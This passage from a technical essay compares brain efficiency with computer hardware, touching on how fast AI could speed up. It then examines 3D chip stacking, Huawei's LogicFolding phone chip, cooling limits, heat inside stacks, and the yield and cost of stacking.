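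A commenter on the contest results objected to the whole comparison. A processor rated at a million FLOP/s can multiply any million pairs of numbers each second, while a person may take minutes to multiply one pair. Simulating the particles in a container of gas might take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but the gas isn't doing that many calculations. Carlsmith estimates how much computing would be enough to match the brain, and a better program might need far less.

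The brain's clearest advantage is that it keeps its memory where it computes. Cannell calculates that a GPU would use about 3,000 joules to read 10¹⁵ bits of synaptic strengths from memory 3 centimetres away. At today's 5 picojoules per bit for DRAM, it would use 5,000 joules. Repeating this 100 times a second would take 300 to 500 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses. This advantage doesn't depend on the tile model, and chip designers can copy it.

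### Efficient but slow

The brain is efficient partly because it is slow. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about a millisecond to travel 10 centimetres. Both the firing rate and the signal speed are about a million times lower than in a computer. People can recognise a complex scene in 0.1 to 1 second, which leaves time for only 10 to 100 steps of about 10 milliseconds each.

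Cannell estimates that an artificial brain with the same size and energy per operation as a human brain would use 10 kilowatts if it ran 1,000 times faster. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost a dollar an hour, and in each hour the machine would do 1,000 hours of thinking. The energy per thought hasn't changed, so a limit on efficiency wouldn't prevent the speed-up. Heat becomes a problem at higher speeds. A brain running a million times faster would use 10 megawatts, about 1,000 times more than its surface could shed if it lost heat at the same rate per square centimetre as a GPU. Designers would have to spread it out, so its signals would have farther to travel.

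Cannell concluded that a superintelligence on conventional hardware couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware with the same clock rate. One participant in the prize thread pointed out that this conclusion is very weak evidence about speed, because assuming equal clock rates already rules out most of the difference. Cannell wrote during the debate that speed was probably the largest single effect of digital minds.

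AI can also use more power than a brain. Byrnes noted that an AI using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. Cannell replied that all the power the world produces, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would run only 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each. But that is far more than the number of human researchers. The two agreed that GPU supply was a much tighter constraint than electricity.

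Cannell's case against an explosion within days therefore depends mainly on how fast companies can design and make chips, and it would hold even if the brain were very inefficient. But the stock of chips he assumed in 2023 is out of date. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the AI chips sold in 2026 have about 15 times the computing power of those sold in 2023.

### Better programs on the same hardware

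A limit on hardware doesn't limit how well a program uses that hardware. Cannell thinks the brain's algorithms are also hard to beat, because distant branches of evolution arrived at similar brains and artificial neural networks often learn similar features. He concedes that this argument is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. One commenter under *Brain Efficiency* mentioned John von Neumann, whose extraordinary abilities presumably didn't require a brain that used much more energy.

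Evolution was also limited to algorithms that work on slow neurons. If a method of recognising objects needed 1,000 consecutive steps, a brain taking 10 milliseconds per step would need 10 seconds, too long for an animal that has to notice a predator. A chip could finish the same steps in microseconds. Another commenter gave the example of calculating a sine. A program with only two clock cycles must look the answer up in an enormous table, while one with 200 cycles can work it out using almost no memory.

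Cannell replied that fetching data from distant memory takes so much energy that parallel methods, which keep data close to where it is used, usually work better. That is a good reason to expect AI to stay largely parallel, but a machine can combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one, a combination that was never available to evolution.

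## What does stacking chips in three dimensions gain?

The brain can keep its memory next to its computation partly because it is three-dimensional. A conventional chip has only one layer of transistors, with ten or more layers of wiring above it, so memory and arithmetic units have to share one flat surface. Stacking puts more layers of transistors or memory over the same area, which shortens the wires and makes room for many more of them.

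### Shorter wires and wider connections

Suppose a flat circuit measures 20 millimetres on each side. If a designer divides it into four stacked layers, each layer needs only a quarter of the area, so its sides are 10 millimetres long. In general, L layers shorten the sides by a factor of √L, so 100 layers shorten them to a tenth of their original length. If the designer arranges the circuit well, the typical wire gets shorter by about the same factor.

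Shortening a wire reduces the energy needed to send a bit by the same proportion, and reduces the delay by at least as much. In a plain wire, resistance and capacitance both grow with length, so halving the length cuts the delay to a quarter. Long wires on real chips have repeaters, which keep the delay roughly proportional to length.

How much this raises the clock rate depends on how much of each cycle signals spend in wires. The last column here assumes 60%, with delay proportional to length:

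| Layers | Edge of each layer | Shortening from the last layer added | Clock rate compared with the flat chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 mm | None | 1 |
| 2 | 14.1 mm | 29% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 11.5 mm | 18% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 10 mm | 13% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 6.3 mm | 5% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2 mm | 0.5% | 2.2 |

Even if wires took no time, the clock in this example would be only 2.5 times as fast, because the gates would still take 40% of the original cycle. Stacking could therefore roughly double serial speed, but only once, and most of that gain comes from the first few layers.

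The table also leaves out the height of the stack. Manufacturers thin silicon to about 50 micrometres for stacking, so a hundred pieces would be 5 millimetres tall, more than the 2-millimetre edge of each piece. A stack with very many layers shortens wires only if each layer is much thinner than 50 micrometres.

Stacking chips can increase the number of connections far more than it shortens the wires. In most AI chips, memory sits beside the processor, so all data moving between them has to cross the processor's edge. Tingbo He, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, explains in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026) that doubling the side of a chip quadruples the room for arithmetic units but only doubles the length of the edge, so bigger processors get less data per arithmetic unit. If the memory is above or below the processor instead, connections can cover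 the whole face, and their number grows as fast as the number of arithmetic units.

With connections 50 micrometres apart, one row around the edge of the 20-millimetre chip has 1,600 of them, and a grid across its face has 160,000. Designers use many rows along the edge, so the real difference is smaller than 100-fold, but it grows with the size of the chip. The extra connections allow more memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can generate text for one user, so they matter more for AI than the modest gain in clock rate.

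### Kurzweil's forecast

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that three-dimensional circuits would succeed the flat chip. He counted the flat integrated circuit as the fifth technology in a series that began with electromechanical calculators and continued through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected flat chips to stop improving by about 2020 and three-dimensional circuits, probably made of carbon nanotubes, to then keep computing power growing exponentially.

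The forecast has come true for memory. The flash memory in phones and laptops now has hundreds of layers of cells, and nearly every leading AI chip uses stacked DRAM. Processors are well behind the forecast. The most advanced ones on sale stack two layers of transistors, which are still made of silicon. Flat chips also kept improving after 2020, so stacking has added to them but not yet replaced them.

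### Four ways to build upwards

Methods of stacking chips differ mainly in how closely they can space the vertical connections. Halving the spacing allows four times as many connections in the same area.

The coarsest form of stacking is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A manufacturer stacks finished DRAM chips and connects them through copper-filled vertical holes, called through-silicon vias, and tiny balls of solder roughly 50 micrometres apart. The stack sits beside the processor on a slab of silicon, which connects them with thousands of short wires. Stacking fits more memory beside the processor, but the data still has to cross the processor's edge.

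In hybrid bonding, the manufacturer polishes two pieces of silicon extremely flat and joins copper pads on one directly to copper pads on the other, without solder. AMD has used this since 2022 to attach extra cache to its desktop and server processors, and later used it to bond arithmetic units on top of a base chip in its AI chips. gentic.news, citing SemiAnalysis, puts the pad spacing at 9 micrometres for Intel's version and 6 for that of TSMC, which manufactures AMD's chips. Huawei's new phone processor has a spacing of 1.5 micrometres, which gives it 16 times as many connections per square millimetre as TSMC's version and 36 times as many as Intel's.

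In monolithic 3D, the manufacturer builds each new layer of transistors or memory directly on top of the last instead of joining finished chips. The layers line up as precisely as the wiring within a chip, so the vertical connections can be less than a micrometre apart. The layers are also very thin, which avoids the problem of height.

The finest-grained method stacks individual transistors in pairs. The two kinds of transistor in a CMOS gate normally lie side by side. Placing one a few tens of nanometres above the other could nearly halve the gate's area. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have all made working laboratory devices, but the industry doesn't expect to sell such chips before the 2030s.

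| Method | Spacing of connections | Connections per mm² | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | About 50 µm | 400 | In nearly all leading AI chips |
| Hybrid bonding (Intel) | 9 µm | 12,000 | In production |
| Hybrid bonding (TSMC) | 6 µm | 28,000 | On sale, with 4.5 µm planned for products in 2030 |
| Hybrid bonding (Huawei) | 1.5 µm | 440,000 | On sale in phones, with 1 µm planned for 2027 |
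| Monolithic 3D | Under 1 µm | Over 1 million | Prototypes |
| Transistors stacked in pairs | Under 0.1 µm | Over 100 million | Laboratory devices |

NVIDIA's current AI chips stack only their memory. The Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly also stack pieces of silicon from TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process, according to Epoch AI. AMD's MI450X already combines an upper piece from TSMC's 2-nanometre process with a base from its 3-nanometre process. The industry plans HBM stacks with 20 layers, and NVIDIA plans in the longer term to place memory directly on top of the processor. NVIDIA also plans to move some of the circuits that control memory from the processor into the base of the HBM stack. It expects this to provide 30% more bandwidth, cut the memory's power use by 15% and free 25% more of the processor's area for computing.

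### Nanotubes and memory on top of silicon

The most advanced monolithic chip so far comes from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT, working with the manufacturer SkyWater. The team presented it at the International Electron Devices Meeting in December 2025. Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* calls it the first such chip to both show clear performance gains and come from a commercial factory.

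Temperature is the main obstacle to building one layer on another. Making good silicon transistors takes around 1,000 °C, which would ruin the finished transistors and metal wiring underneath. SkyWater can add carbon-nanotube transistors at much lower temperatures, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundry Monolithic 3D* (2025) reports that every manufacturing step above the silicon stayed at or below 415 °C.

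The chip stores data in resistive memory, a thin film that a voltage pulse can switch between high and low electrical resistance. Every memory cell needs a transistor to select it. Ordinarily these transistors are in the silicon layer, so a large memory array takes up a lot of silicon. The team made them out of nanotubes instead and placed them above the silicon. That left room beneath the array for the circuits that detect each cell's weak signal and turn it into a 0 or a 1. With more of these circuits, the chip can read more cells at once.

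In tests, the 3D chip had 4 times the read bandwidth and computing throughput of a flat chip with the same area and kind of memory. Latency was the same, so the 3D chip delivered more data at once but didn't deliver any single piece sooner.

The comparison is fair, since SkyWater used the same 90/130-nanometre process for both designs. *Lab-to-Fab Monolithic 3D Integrated Carbon Nanotube Transistors* (Yu, 2024) had also shown on SkyWater's wafers that memory with nanotube transistors performed about as well as memory with silicon ones. The test measures the benefit of the layout, but leading manufacturers moved past this generation of technology in the mid-2000s, so the chip itself would be far slower than a current AI processor. Nobody has yet shown that nanotube transistors work as well at modern sizes and in the billions.

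The gains were larger in simulations of taller versions of the chip, which had more layers of memory and computing. These performed up to 12 times as well as flat chips on AI workloads, including some based on Meta's Llama models.

The team also sees a realistic path to a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement in energy × delay, the energy a task takes multiplied by the time it takes. A 100-fold improvement could mean finishing a task 10 times faster with a tenth of the energy, and a 1,000-fold improvement could mean a factor of about 32 in each. A chip that reads more data in parallel also finishes a large task sooner, so much of the improvement could come from higher throughput, with little or no gain in serial speed. If both test chips used the same energy, the fourfold gain in throughput is also a fourfold gain in energy × delay. The remaining factor of 25 to 250 depends on chips that nobody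 has built. Yu projected a more than fivefold improvement for a design with the same area and memory capacity as a flat one.

### Huawei's folded phone chip

Huawei now mass-produces stacked chips, partly because it had few alternatives. Export controls keep China from buying the lithography machines that other manufacturers use to make their smallest transistors. Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that on 25 May 2026 Huawei announced LogicFolding, a technique that would let it fit more transistors over each square millimetre without those machines. The first chip to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in a folding phone in September, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026).

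LogicFolding splits each of the slowest rows of gates, which limit the clock rate, across two layers. A signal can then take a vertical link a few micrometres long instead of a much longer wire across the chip. This works only if the links are nearly as close together as the chip's top wires, which are 720 nanometres apart. If the links are farther apart, the wires have to spread out to reach them and come back together on the other side, which adds back much of the length saved. Tingbo He recommends spacing the links no more than about three times as far apart as the wires, and a spacing of 1.5 micrometres is about twice as far.

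At that spacing, a chip of about 121 square millimetres has room for 54 million links, which is consistent with Huawei's figure of more than 50 million. Only 10 to 15% of the links carry signals, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026), and most of the others help distribute power.

Huawei's main claims are that transistor density rose by about 55%, from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre, and that the power efficiency of the CPU's fastest core rose by 41%. The wires in one typical core became about 30% shorter, close to the 29% that simple geometry predicts for two layers. A later Huawei paper gives a typical reduction of 20%, and up to 70% for some critical paths.

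Some of these claims can be compared with tests by the Chinese hardware reviewers Geekerwan, which 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026) reports:

| Compared with the flat Kirin 9030 Pro | Huawei's figure | Geekerwan's test |
|---|---|---|
| CPU speed, single core | 12.7% higher peak clock | 14% higher score |
| CPU speed, all cores | 23% higher | 20% higher score |
| CPU power | 41% lower in the fastest core at equal performance | Over 30% lower at equal clock rate |

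So the gains are real and close to Huawei's figures. Huawei has described the 41% both as a gain in performance per watt, which would reduce power by 29%, and as a cut in power, which would raise performance per watt by 69%. Geekerwan's result is compatible with either. The benchmark wasn't adapted to Huawei's operating system, which held down the clock rate of the faster cores during the test, so 快科技 expects real performance to be 10 to 15% higher.

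In games, the chip came close to some leading phones in frame rate per watt, though *Kirin возвращается в большую игру* (2026) notes that the phones ran at different resolutions. Apple's A19 Pro still scored 89% higher on a single core. Huawei plans to raise the clock from 3.1 GHz in 2026 to 4 GHz in 2029, which is slower than the 5 to 6 GHz that flat desktop processors reached by 2022.

### How much of the gain comes from folding?

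Huawei's density figures are higher than the usual industry formula would give. Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) cites a consultant, Wu Zihao, who calculates that Huawei's formula inflates the result by 35.7%, so its 238 million transistors per square millimetre would be 175 million by the usual formula. A teardown of the older, flat chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro, supports this. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that the chip's transistor gates are 57 nanometres apart in rows 228 nanometres high. Huawei's formula gives 154 million transistors per square millimetre for these dimensions, while Epoch AI lists the same process at 113 million. But Huawei used its formula for both chips, so the increase of about 54% between them doesn't depend on the choice of formula.

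Huawei also calculates density by dividing the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one. Two layers as dense as the old flat chip would have doubled the figure to 310 million, so the new chip's layers are less dense on average. SemiAnalysis points out in TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* that AMD's MI450X would reach 460 million by the same method. That is more than Huawei's target of 400 million for 2031.

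The new chip also contains much more silicon. Its two pieces measure 120.65 square millimetres each, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), while Ahmad and Wagner estimate the flat chip at about 140 square millimetres. The total is about 70% larger, and Huawei used some of the extra silicon to double the graphics processor's computing units and cache. A flat chip with that much silicon would also have been faster, but it would have taken up more space in the phone.

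Most of the energy saving in the chip's AI processor comes from running more circuits more slowly, an old technique that also works on a flat chip. TrendForce reports that the processor does the same 29 trillion operations a second as before at a 63% lower clock rate, so it must do about 2.7 times as much in each cycle, presumably because it has more arithmetic units. The slower clock let Huawei lower the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. Switching energy grows with the square of the voltage, so this alone saves 58%, out of a total reported saving of 66%. The rest would require about 19% less capacitance per operation, which is plausible if wires are 20% shorter.

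Folding probably did more for the CPU. Its voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, which saves 33%, and a further 12% cut in capacitance would bring the total saving to the 41% Huawei reports. Shorter wires explain both reductions. They have less capacitance, and signals cross them sooner, so the gates can work more slowly at a lower voltage. But Huawei also changed how it synchronises the chip's clock signals after manufacture, which it says added over 5% to performance independently of folding.

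### Is it new?

Manufacturers have discussed stacking logic on logic for five decades but have rarely done it because of the cost. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* dismisses LogicFolding as a new name for advanced packaging, and the chip on sale partly supports that view. One piece holds most of the logic. The other is mostly cache and input/output circuits, according to Downing (2026) in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. The second piece resembles the cache that AMD has bonded to its processors for years.

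Huawei divides the circuit more finely than AMD does. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* explains that each major block spans both layers. In the fastest CPU core, the small caches lie directly beneath the circuits that load data from them, whereas AMD adds one large cache shared by several cores. Tingbo He calls the first version deliberately conservative, with folding only along selected critical paths. Fully spreading ordinary logic over both layers is mostly left for later chips.

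Stacking also takes up some space. About 80,000 through-silicon vias carry power and signals up through the lower piece, and the clearance around them takes up 8% of its usable area. Each vertical link also adds a little resistance and capacitance, so Tingbo He proposes adding a layer only if the shorter wires save more time than the vertical links add.

### Yield, and what folding could do for AI chips

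Yield is the share of chips that work. Tingbo He says the bonding step has a yield of nearly 100%, helped by spare links that can replace faulty ones. According to Caixin, she also said the whole chip's yield is slightly better than its predecessor's. No independent figure is available. Because Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones, IT之家 suspects that the yield after packaging is still low.

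AI processors are much larger than phone chips, and when faults are scattered evenly over a wafer, the share of chips that work falls exponentially with chip area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same fault rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would. If a stack needs two working chips, about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1% of the AI stacks.

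This example doubles the amount of silicon, which makes stacking look worse than it is. Folding an 800-square-millimetre chip into two pieces of 400 leaves the total area unchanged, so the yield stays at 12% before any bonding losses. Testing the pieces first and stacking only the good ones would raise the yield, since 35% of the smaller pieces would work. But Huawei has favoured bonding whole wafers, according to an engineer quoted by TechSoda, and that joins good pieces to bad ones. Designers of AI chips include spare units and switch off faulty ones, so real yields are higher than these figures.

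Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in its Ascend AI processors from 2030. Epoch AI expects three benefits: more arithmetic in the same area, shorter paths within the chip and, if Huawei also bonds memory to the processor's face, much more bandwidth. Huawei needs all of them, since its 2026 chip has about half the 8-bit performance of NVIDIA's H100 from 2022.

Folding won't close this gap by itself, because NVIDIA expects to stack logic two years earlier than Huawei and with smaller transistors. Epoch AI estimates that the two stacked layers in NVIDIA's Feynman chip would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre in 2028, compared with 137 million in Huawei's flat chip of that year. Folding a chip of that density perfectly into two layers would give Huawei 274 million, a little over half of Feynman's figure. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031, but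 Epoch AI thinks a folded chip with that density would be less power-efficient and more expensive than a flat chip made with such a process.

Huawei also projects that "hardware integration" in its AI systems will grow more than 100-fold by 2035. Increasing transistor density from 155 to 400 million per square millimetre contributes a factor of only 2.6. Nearly all the rest would have to come from larger packages and connecting more chips.

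### Which gains can repeat?

Moving a processor's memory connections from its edge to its face brings a very large one-time gain. Finer bonding can add to it for a few years. Huawei plans to reduce the spacing between links from 1.5 micrometres to 0.72, which would fit over four times as many in the same area. The links would then be as close together as the chip's top wires, and reducing the spacing further would help little unless the wires shrank too. Stacking transistors in pairs is also a one-time gain, since it at most halves the area of a gate.

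The saving from lower voltage can't be repeated many times either. Huawei's AI processor already runs at 0.55 volts, close to the practical minimum of 0.5 volts given in one of the studies cited by Ho and colleagues.

Each added layer can increase memory capacity, but it doesn't necessarily increase bandwidth. The layers in an HBM stack share one set of wires to the processor, so doubling the layers doubles the capacity without delivering data any faster. A monolithic chip that alternates layers of memory and arithmetic could give every memory layer its own short links to the arithmetic circuits next to it. Memory, bandwidth and throughput would then all grow with the number of layers. The simulated gains from taller versions of the SkyWater chip depend on adding layers in this way.

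Each new layer adds the same amount of silicon, so the percentage gain falls from 100% for the second layer to 50% for the third and 33% for the fourth. To keep doubling the total, designers would have to go from 2 layers to 4, then 8, reaching 64 after five doublings. That would take ten years at the traditional pace of Moore's law, if they could cool and afford such a stack. Throughput could then be 32 times that of a two-layer chip with the same area. In the earlier example, where wires cause 60% of the delay, the clock would be only 1.7 times as fast.

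## How many layers can be stacked before heat and cost stop it?

Heat is the first obstacle to a 64-layer processor. Each layer produces more heat, but all of it has to leave through the same outer surface. An H100 draws 700 watts through a chip of about 8 square centimetres, or roughly 86 watts per square centimetre (W/cm²). The true figure is a bit lower, because some of the power goes to the memory beside the chip. Eight such layers would give off about 690 W/cm², and 64 would give off about 5,500 W/cm², not much less than the surface of the Sun.

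### Cooling the outside

Data centres cool most of their AI chips with cold plates, which are metal blocks that sit on top of the packaged chip and have liquid flowing through them. *The data center cooling state of play 2025* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) puts the capacity of existing plates at about 100 W/cm², enough for one layer like the H100's. The cold plate for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin GPU, which has very fine channels and a film of liquid metal between plate and chip, already exceeds this. *DeepStack* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model of AI processors with memory stacked on top, gives its capacity as at least 134 W/cm².

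Forecasts of how much heat cold plates can handle vary widely. Electronics360 reports an industry view that ordinary ones can't handle more than about 2 kilowatts per chip, but it also reports that the manufacturer CoolIT claims to have reached 15 kilowatts.

The material between the chip and the coolant holds in much of the heat. Microsoft therefore etched channels about as wide as a human hair into the back of the chip, so the coolant touches the silicon. The channels have to be deep enough not to clog but shallow enough not to weaken the chip. In laboratory tests in 2025, they removed heat up to three times better than cold plates and cut the maximum temperature rise inside a GPU by 65%, according to Bolgar's *AI chips are getting hotter*. The method can remove more than 1,000 W/cm², according to Microsoft's *Microfluidics cooling* (2025).

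Later tests used more realistic hardware. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft cooled a working NVIDIA GH200 this way. Each watt heated the GPU 51 to 60% less than before. The reduction for the memory was only 27 to 37%, because it still had a cold plate. Over six months, Microsoft recorded nine possible clogs in about 4,370 observations.

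TSMC formed tiny pillars on the back of its test chips and pumped water between them. At a high flow rate, the water removed 5.3 kilowatts of heat from heaters covering roughly 14 square centimetres, an average of about 370 W/cm². Peking University has reached 3,000 W/cm² in the laboratory by using jets of liquid to feed cooling channels.

| Cooling method | Heat removed (W/cm²) | H100-like layers it could serve | Source |
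|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cold plate | About 100 | 1 | Tom's Hardware |
| Vera Rubin's cold plate | At least 134 | 1 | Mo and colleagues |
| Pillars on the chip (TSMC) | Roughly 370 | 4 | Ahmad and colleagues |
| Channels in the chip (Microsoft) | Over 1,000 | 11 | Microsoft |
| Channels fed by jets | 3,000 | 34 | Peking University |

These figures come from different chips, flow rates and temperatures, so they are only a rough guide. Chips with internal cooling channels are not yet widely produced. *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (2026) attributes this to problems with packaging, reliability, maintenance and cost.

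### Heat from the inner layers

Even perfect cooling on the outside would leave the inner layers hot, because their heat has to pass through the others. The main obstacle is the material between the silicon layers. In *Resolving the "Thermal Labyrinth" inside 3D-IC Stacks*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well each part of a stack of two bonded chips conducts heat. Silicon had a conductivity of 127 watts per metre per kelvin, but the fine wiring, which has insulation between its metal lines, had only 1 to 3. The layer of copper pads that joined the chips had more than 9.

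Suppose that each layer of a stack has 5 micrometres of wiring that conducts 2 watts per metre per kelvin, 50 micrometres of silicon and 3 micrometres of bonding. When the heat of one H100-like layer passes through, the temperature drops by about 2.8°C. With the cooler on top of eight layers, the top layer has to pass on the heat of the seven below it, the next layer the heat of six, and so on. The bottom layer is therefore 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 times 2.8°C hotter than the top one:

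| Layers | Heat leaving the top (W/cm²) | Bottom layer hotter than top layer by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 172 | 3°C |
| 4 | 344 | 17°C |
| 8 | 688 | 78°C |
| 16 | 1,376 | 330°C |

Doubling the number of layers doubles the heat at the surface but roughly quadruples the temperature difference inside. Hot spots in real chips make the problem worse.

Rich, Demirel and colleagues at Stanford reach a similar conclusion using detailed simulations in *The Future of Cooling 3D ICs*. They find that with only four layers of AI accelerators, the stack itself becomes the main obstacle to removing heat, rather than the heat sink. They propose replacing some of the insulation between layers with a diamond film, which conducts heat about 500 times better and still insulates electrically. The film grows at 400°C or less, so it doesn't damage the circuits underneath. It spreads heat sideways to metal columns,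 which carry it upwards.

In a hardware test, a heater 30 micrometres wide reached 304°C on ordinary insulation and 48°C with the diamond and columns. In simulations calibrated on this test, a chip could stack 12 accelerator layers instead of 3 at a peak temperature of about 124°C, and the columns took up only 5.5% extra area. The test had just one heated layer, so the 12-layer stack is still a forecast.

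How much diamond helps depends on where it is placed. Guo and colleagues simulated replacing the silicon base of their chips with better heat conductors. Silicon carbide helped, but going from silicon carbide to diamond added less, even though diamond conducts heat five times as well, because the wiring and bonding layers had become the bottleneck.

Liquid could also flow between the layers. Ricardo Bianchini of Microsoft described a design to Bolgar in which coolant runs around pillars between stacked chips. The cooling surface would grow with the number of layers, which would remove the basic obstacle. But the liquid needs a gap, and every electrical connection would have to cross it inside a pillar. The connections would be longer and much farther apart than in hybrid bonding, which would reduce the benefit of stacking.

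### Why memory is easier to stack

A memory layer gives off much less heat than a logic layer because only a small part of it is active at any moment. Mo and colleagues estimate that a processor giving off 100 watts would be 57°C warmer than its surroundings with one layer of DRAM on top, and 68°C warmer with twelve. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (Barua, Udoy and Aziz, 2026) explains that stacking logic on logic is harder because hot spots in different layers can line up vertically. Designers can reduce this overlap by placing busy circuits above less active ones.

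However, memory tolerates less heat than processors do. DRAM stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and the charge leaks faster at higher temperatures, so the chip has to refresh it more often. Mo and colleagues treat 95°C as the absolute limit and 85°C as a safer target, while the Stanford team allows 125°C for its accelerators. A processor also heats any memory stacked on top of it. All the designs that met the 85°C target gave off less than about 80 W/cm², which is slightly below the H100's output.

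The Belgian research centre imec simulated a harder case in December 2025, with four HBM stacks of twelve DRAM chips each placed directly on a GPU and the cooler on top of the memory. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) reports that the GPU reached 141.7°C, compared with 69.1°C when the memory sat beside it under the same cooling. This is far worse than Mo and colleagues' estimate, probably because Mo and colleagues used one average resistance for the whole chip, while imec modelled hot spots and joined the memory to the GPU with small solder bumps.

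imec then made several changes:

- It removed the base chip under each memory stack, merged memory stacks and improved the plain silicon that helps conduct heat.
- It cooled the package from below as well as from above.
- It halved the GPU's clock rate, which lowered the peak from 120°C to below 100°C but slowed training steps by 28%.

Together, the changes brought the peak down to 70.8°C. The slower clock accounts for at least 20 degrees of the 71-degree drop. Training slowed by much less than half, presumably because the GPU spends most of each step waiting for data. Although each GPU takes longer to finish a step, imec still expects the stacked package to have higher throughput for its size, since it holds four GPUs instead of one or two.

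The order of the layers matters too. *Thermal Analysis of a 3D Stacked High-Performance Commercial Microprocessor* (2020) finds that a two-layer processor ran about 5°C hotter than a flat one when the logic was next to the heat sink, and 9°C hotter when the memory was. imec is now studying GPUs stacked on top of memory. This cools the GPU better, but all its power and outside signals must pass through the memory.

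Buffering may limit the number of memory layers before heat does. Data takes time to arrive, so the processor needs buffer space for all the data in transit. At 13 terabytes per second and a delay of 100 nanoseconds, that is 1.3 megabytes, and each additional connected layer adds to it. In Mo and colleagues' model, useful bandwidth peaks at about nine layers, and a twelve-layer stack delivers 40% less than the peak.

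Stacked memory can also raise serial speed. The best four-layer designs studied generated text for a single user up to 2.8 times as fast as H200-like chips with the same total silicon area. With 1,024 users, they were only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

### More layers at a lower clock rate

Designers can stack more logic layers without producing more heat by running each layer more slowly and at a lower voltage. If voltage falls in proportion to the clock rate, power falls with the cube of the clock rate. Eight layers at half the clock rate would then give off as much heat as one layer at full speed (8 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1). They would do four times as much work per second, but a series of steps that must run in order would take twice as long.

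Voltage can't fall that far on most chips. If a chip starts at 0.7 volts and needs at least 0.5, its clock rate can drop by only 29% before the voltage reaches its minimum. At that point, 2.7 layers produce as much heat as one layer did at full speed, and total throughput roughly doubles. Slowing the chip further would reduce each layer's heat and throughput by the same proportion, so adding layers within the same heat limit would not increase total throughput.

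Stacking also lowers the heat per operation, because it shortens the wires. Suppose wires use 60% of a flat chip's energy. Folding the chip into four layers halves the length of the wires, so each operation takes 70% as much energy, and the heat per square centimetre rises 2.8-fold instead of fourfold. Bringing memory closer to the logic could save even more energy.

So there is no fixed maximum number of layers, and today's chips still give off far more heat than Landauer's limit requires. More efficient layers would allow taller stacks, but the temperature inside the stack limits the gain. If each layer gave off a hundredth of today's heat, a stack could have 100 times as many layers while releasing the same heat through its surface, but only about 10 times as many while keeping the same temperature difference between its interior and its surface.

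### Yield and cost

Caixin notes that the yield of a stack is the product of the yields of its layers. If 90% of layers work and the manufacturer stacks them without testing, only 43% (0.9⁸) of eight-layer stacks have no defective layers. If each of the seven bonds between layers succeeds 98% of the time, the share of working stacks falls to 37%.

Testing the layers before bonding them avoids most of this waste. Out of 800 layers, 720 work, which is enough for 90 stacks, and about 78 of those stacks survive bonding. Without testing, the same 800 layers would give 37 good stacks. But whole-wafer bonding and monolithic 3D don't let a manufacturer select the good layers.

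These methods depend more on repair. Memory chips have spare rows and columns that can replace faulty ones. If repair raises the share of usable layers from 90% to 99%, then 92% of untested eight-layer stacks have no bad layer. AI processors can also be kept usable by switching off faulty units, but a fault in shared wiring or the clock circuit can still ruin the chip.

The links between layers need spares as well. Ahmad and colleagues report that Applied Materials and EV Group bonded wafers with links 0.45 micrometres apart, and that 98% of chains of 20 million links worked, which means about one link in a billion was faulty. At this spacing, an 800-square-millimetre AI chip would have about 4 billion links. Around four of them would fail, so nearly every chip would be defective without spares.

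Even with perfect yield, stacks would be expensive, because each layer of logic goes through nearly all the manufacturing steps of a flat chip. Eight layers therefore cost about eight times as much as one, plus the cost of bonding. Stacking mostly fits more transistors into less space at the same price per transistor, whereas Moore's law made each transistor cheaper.

### Why flash memory can have hundreds of layers

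Flash manufacturers avoid most of this cost by patterning many layers at once. They deposit a stack of alternating thin films, etch billions of narrow holes through it and line the holes with silicon and a material that traps charge. A memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses one of the conducting films. Adding a layer of cells takes only a few more films and slightly deeper holes, while adding a layer of logic takes another long series of patterning steps.

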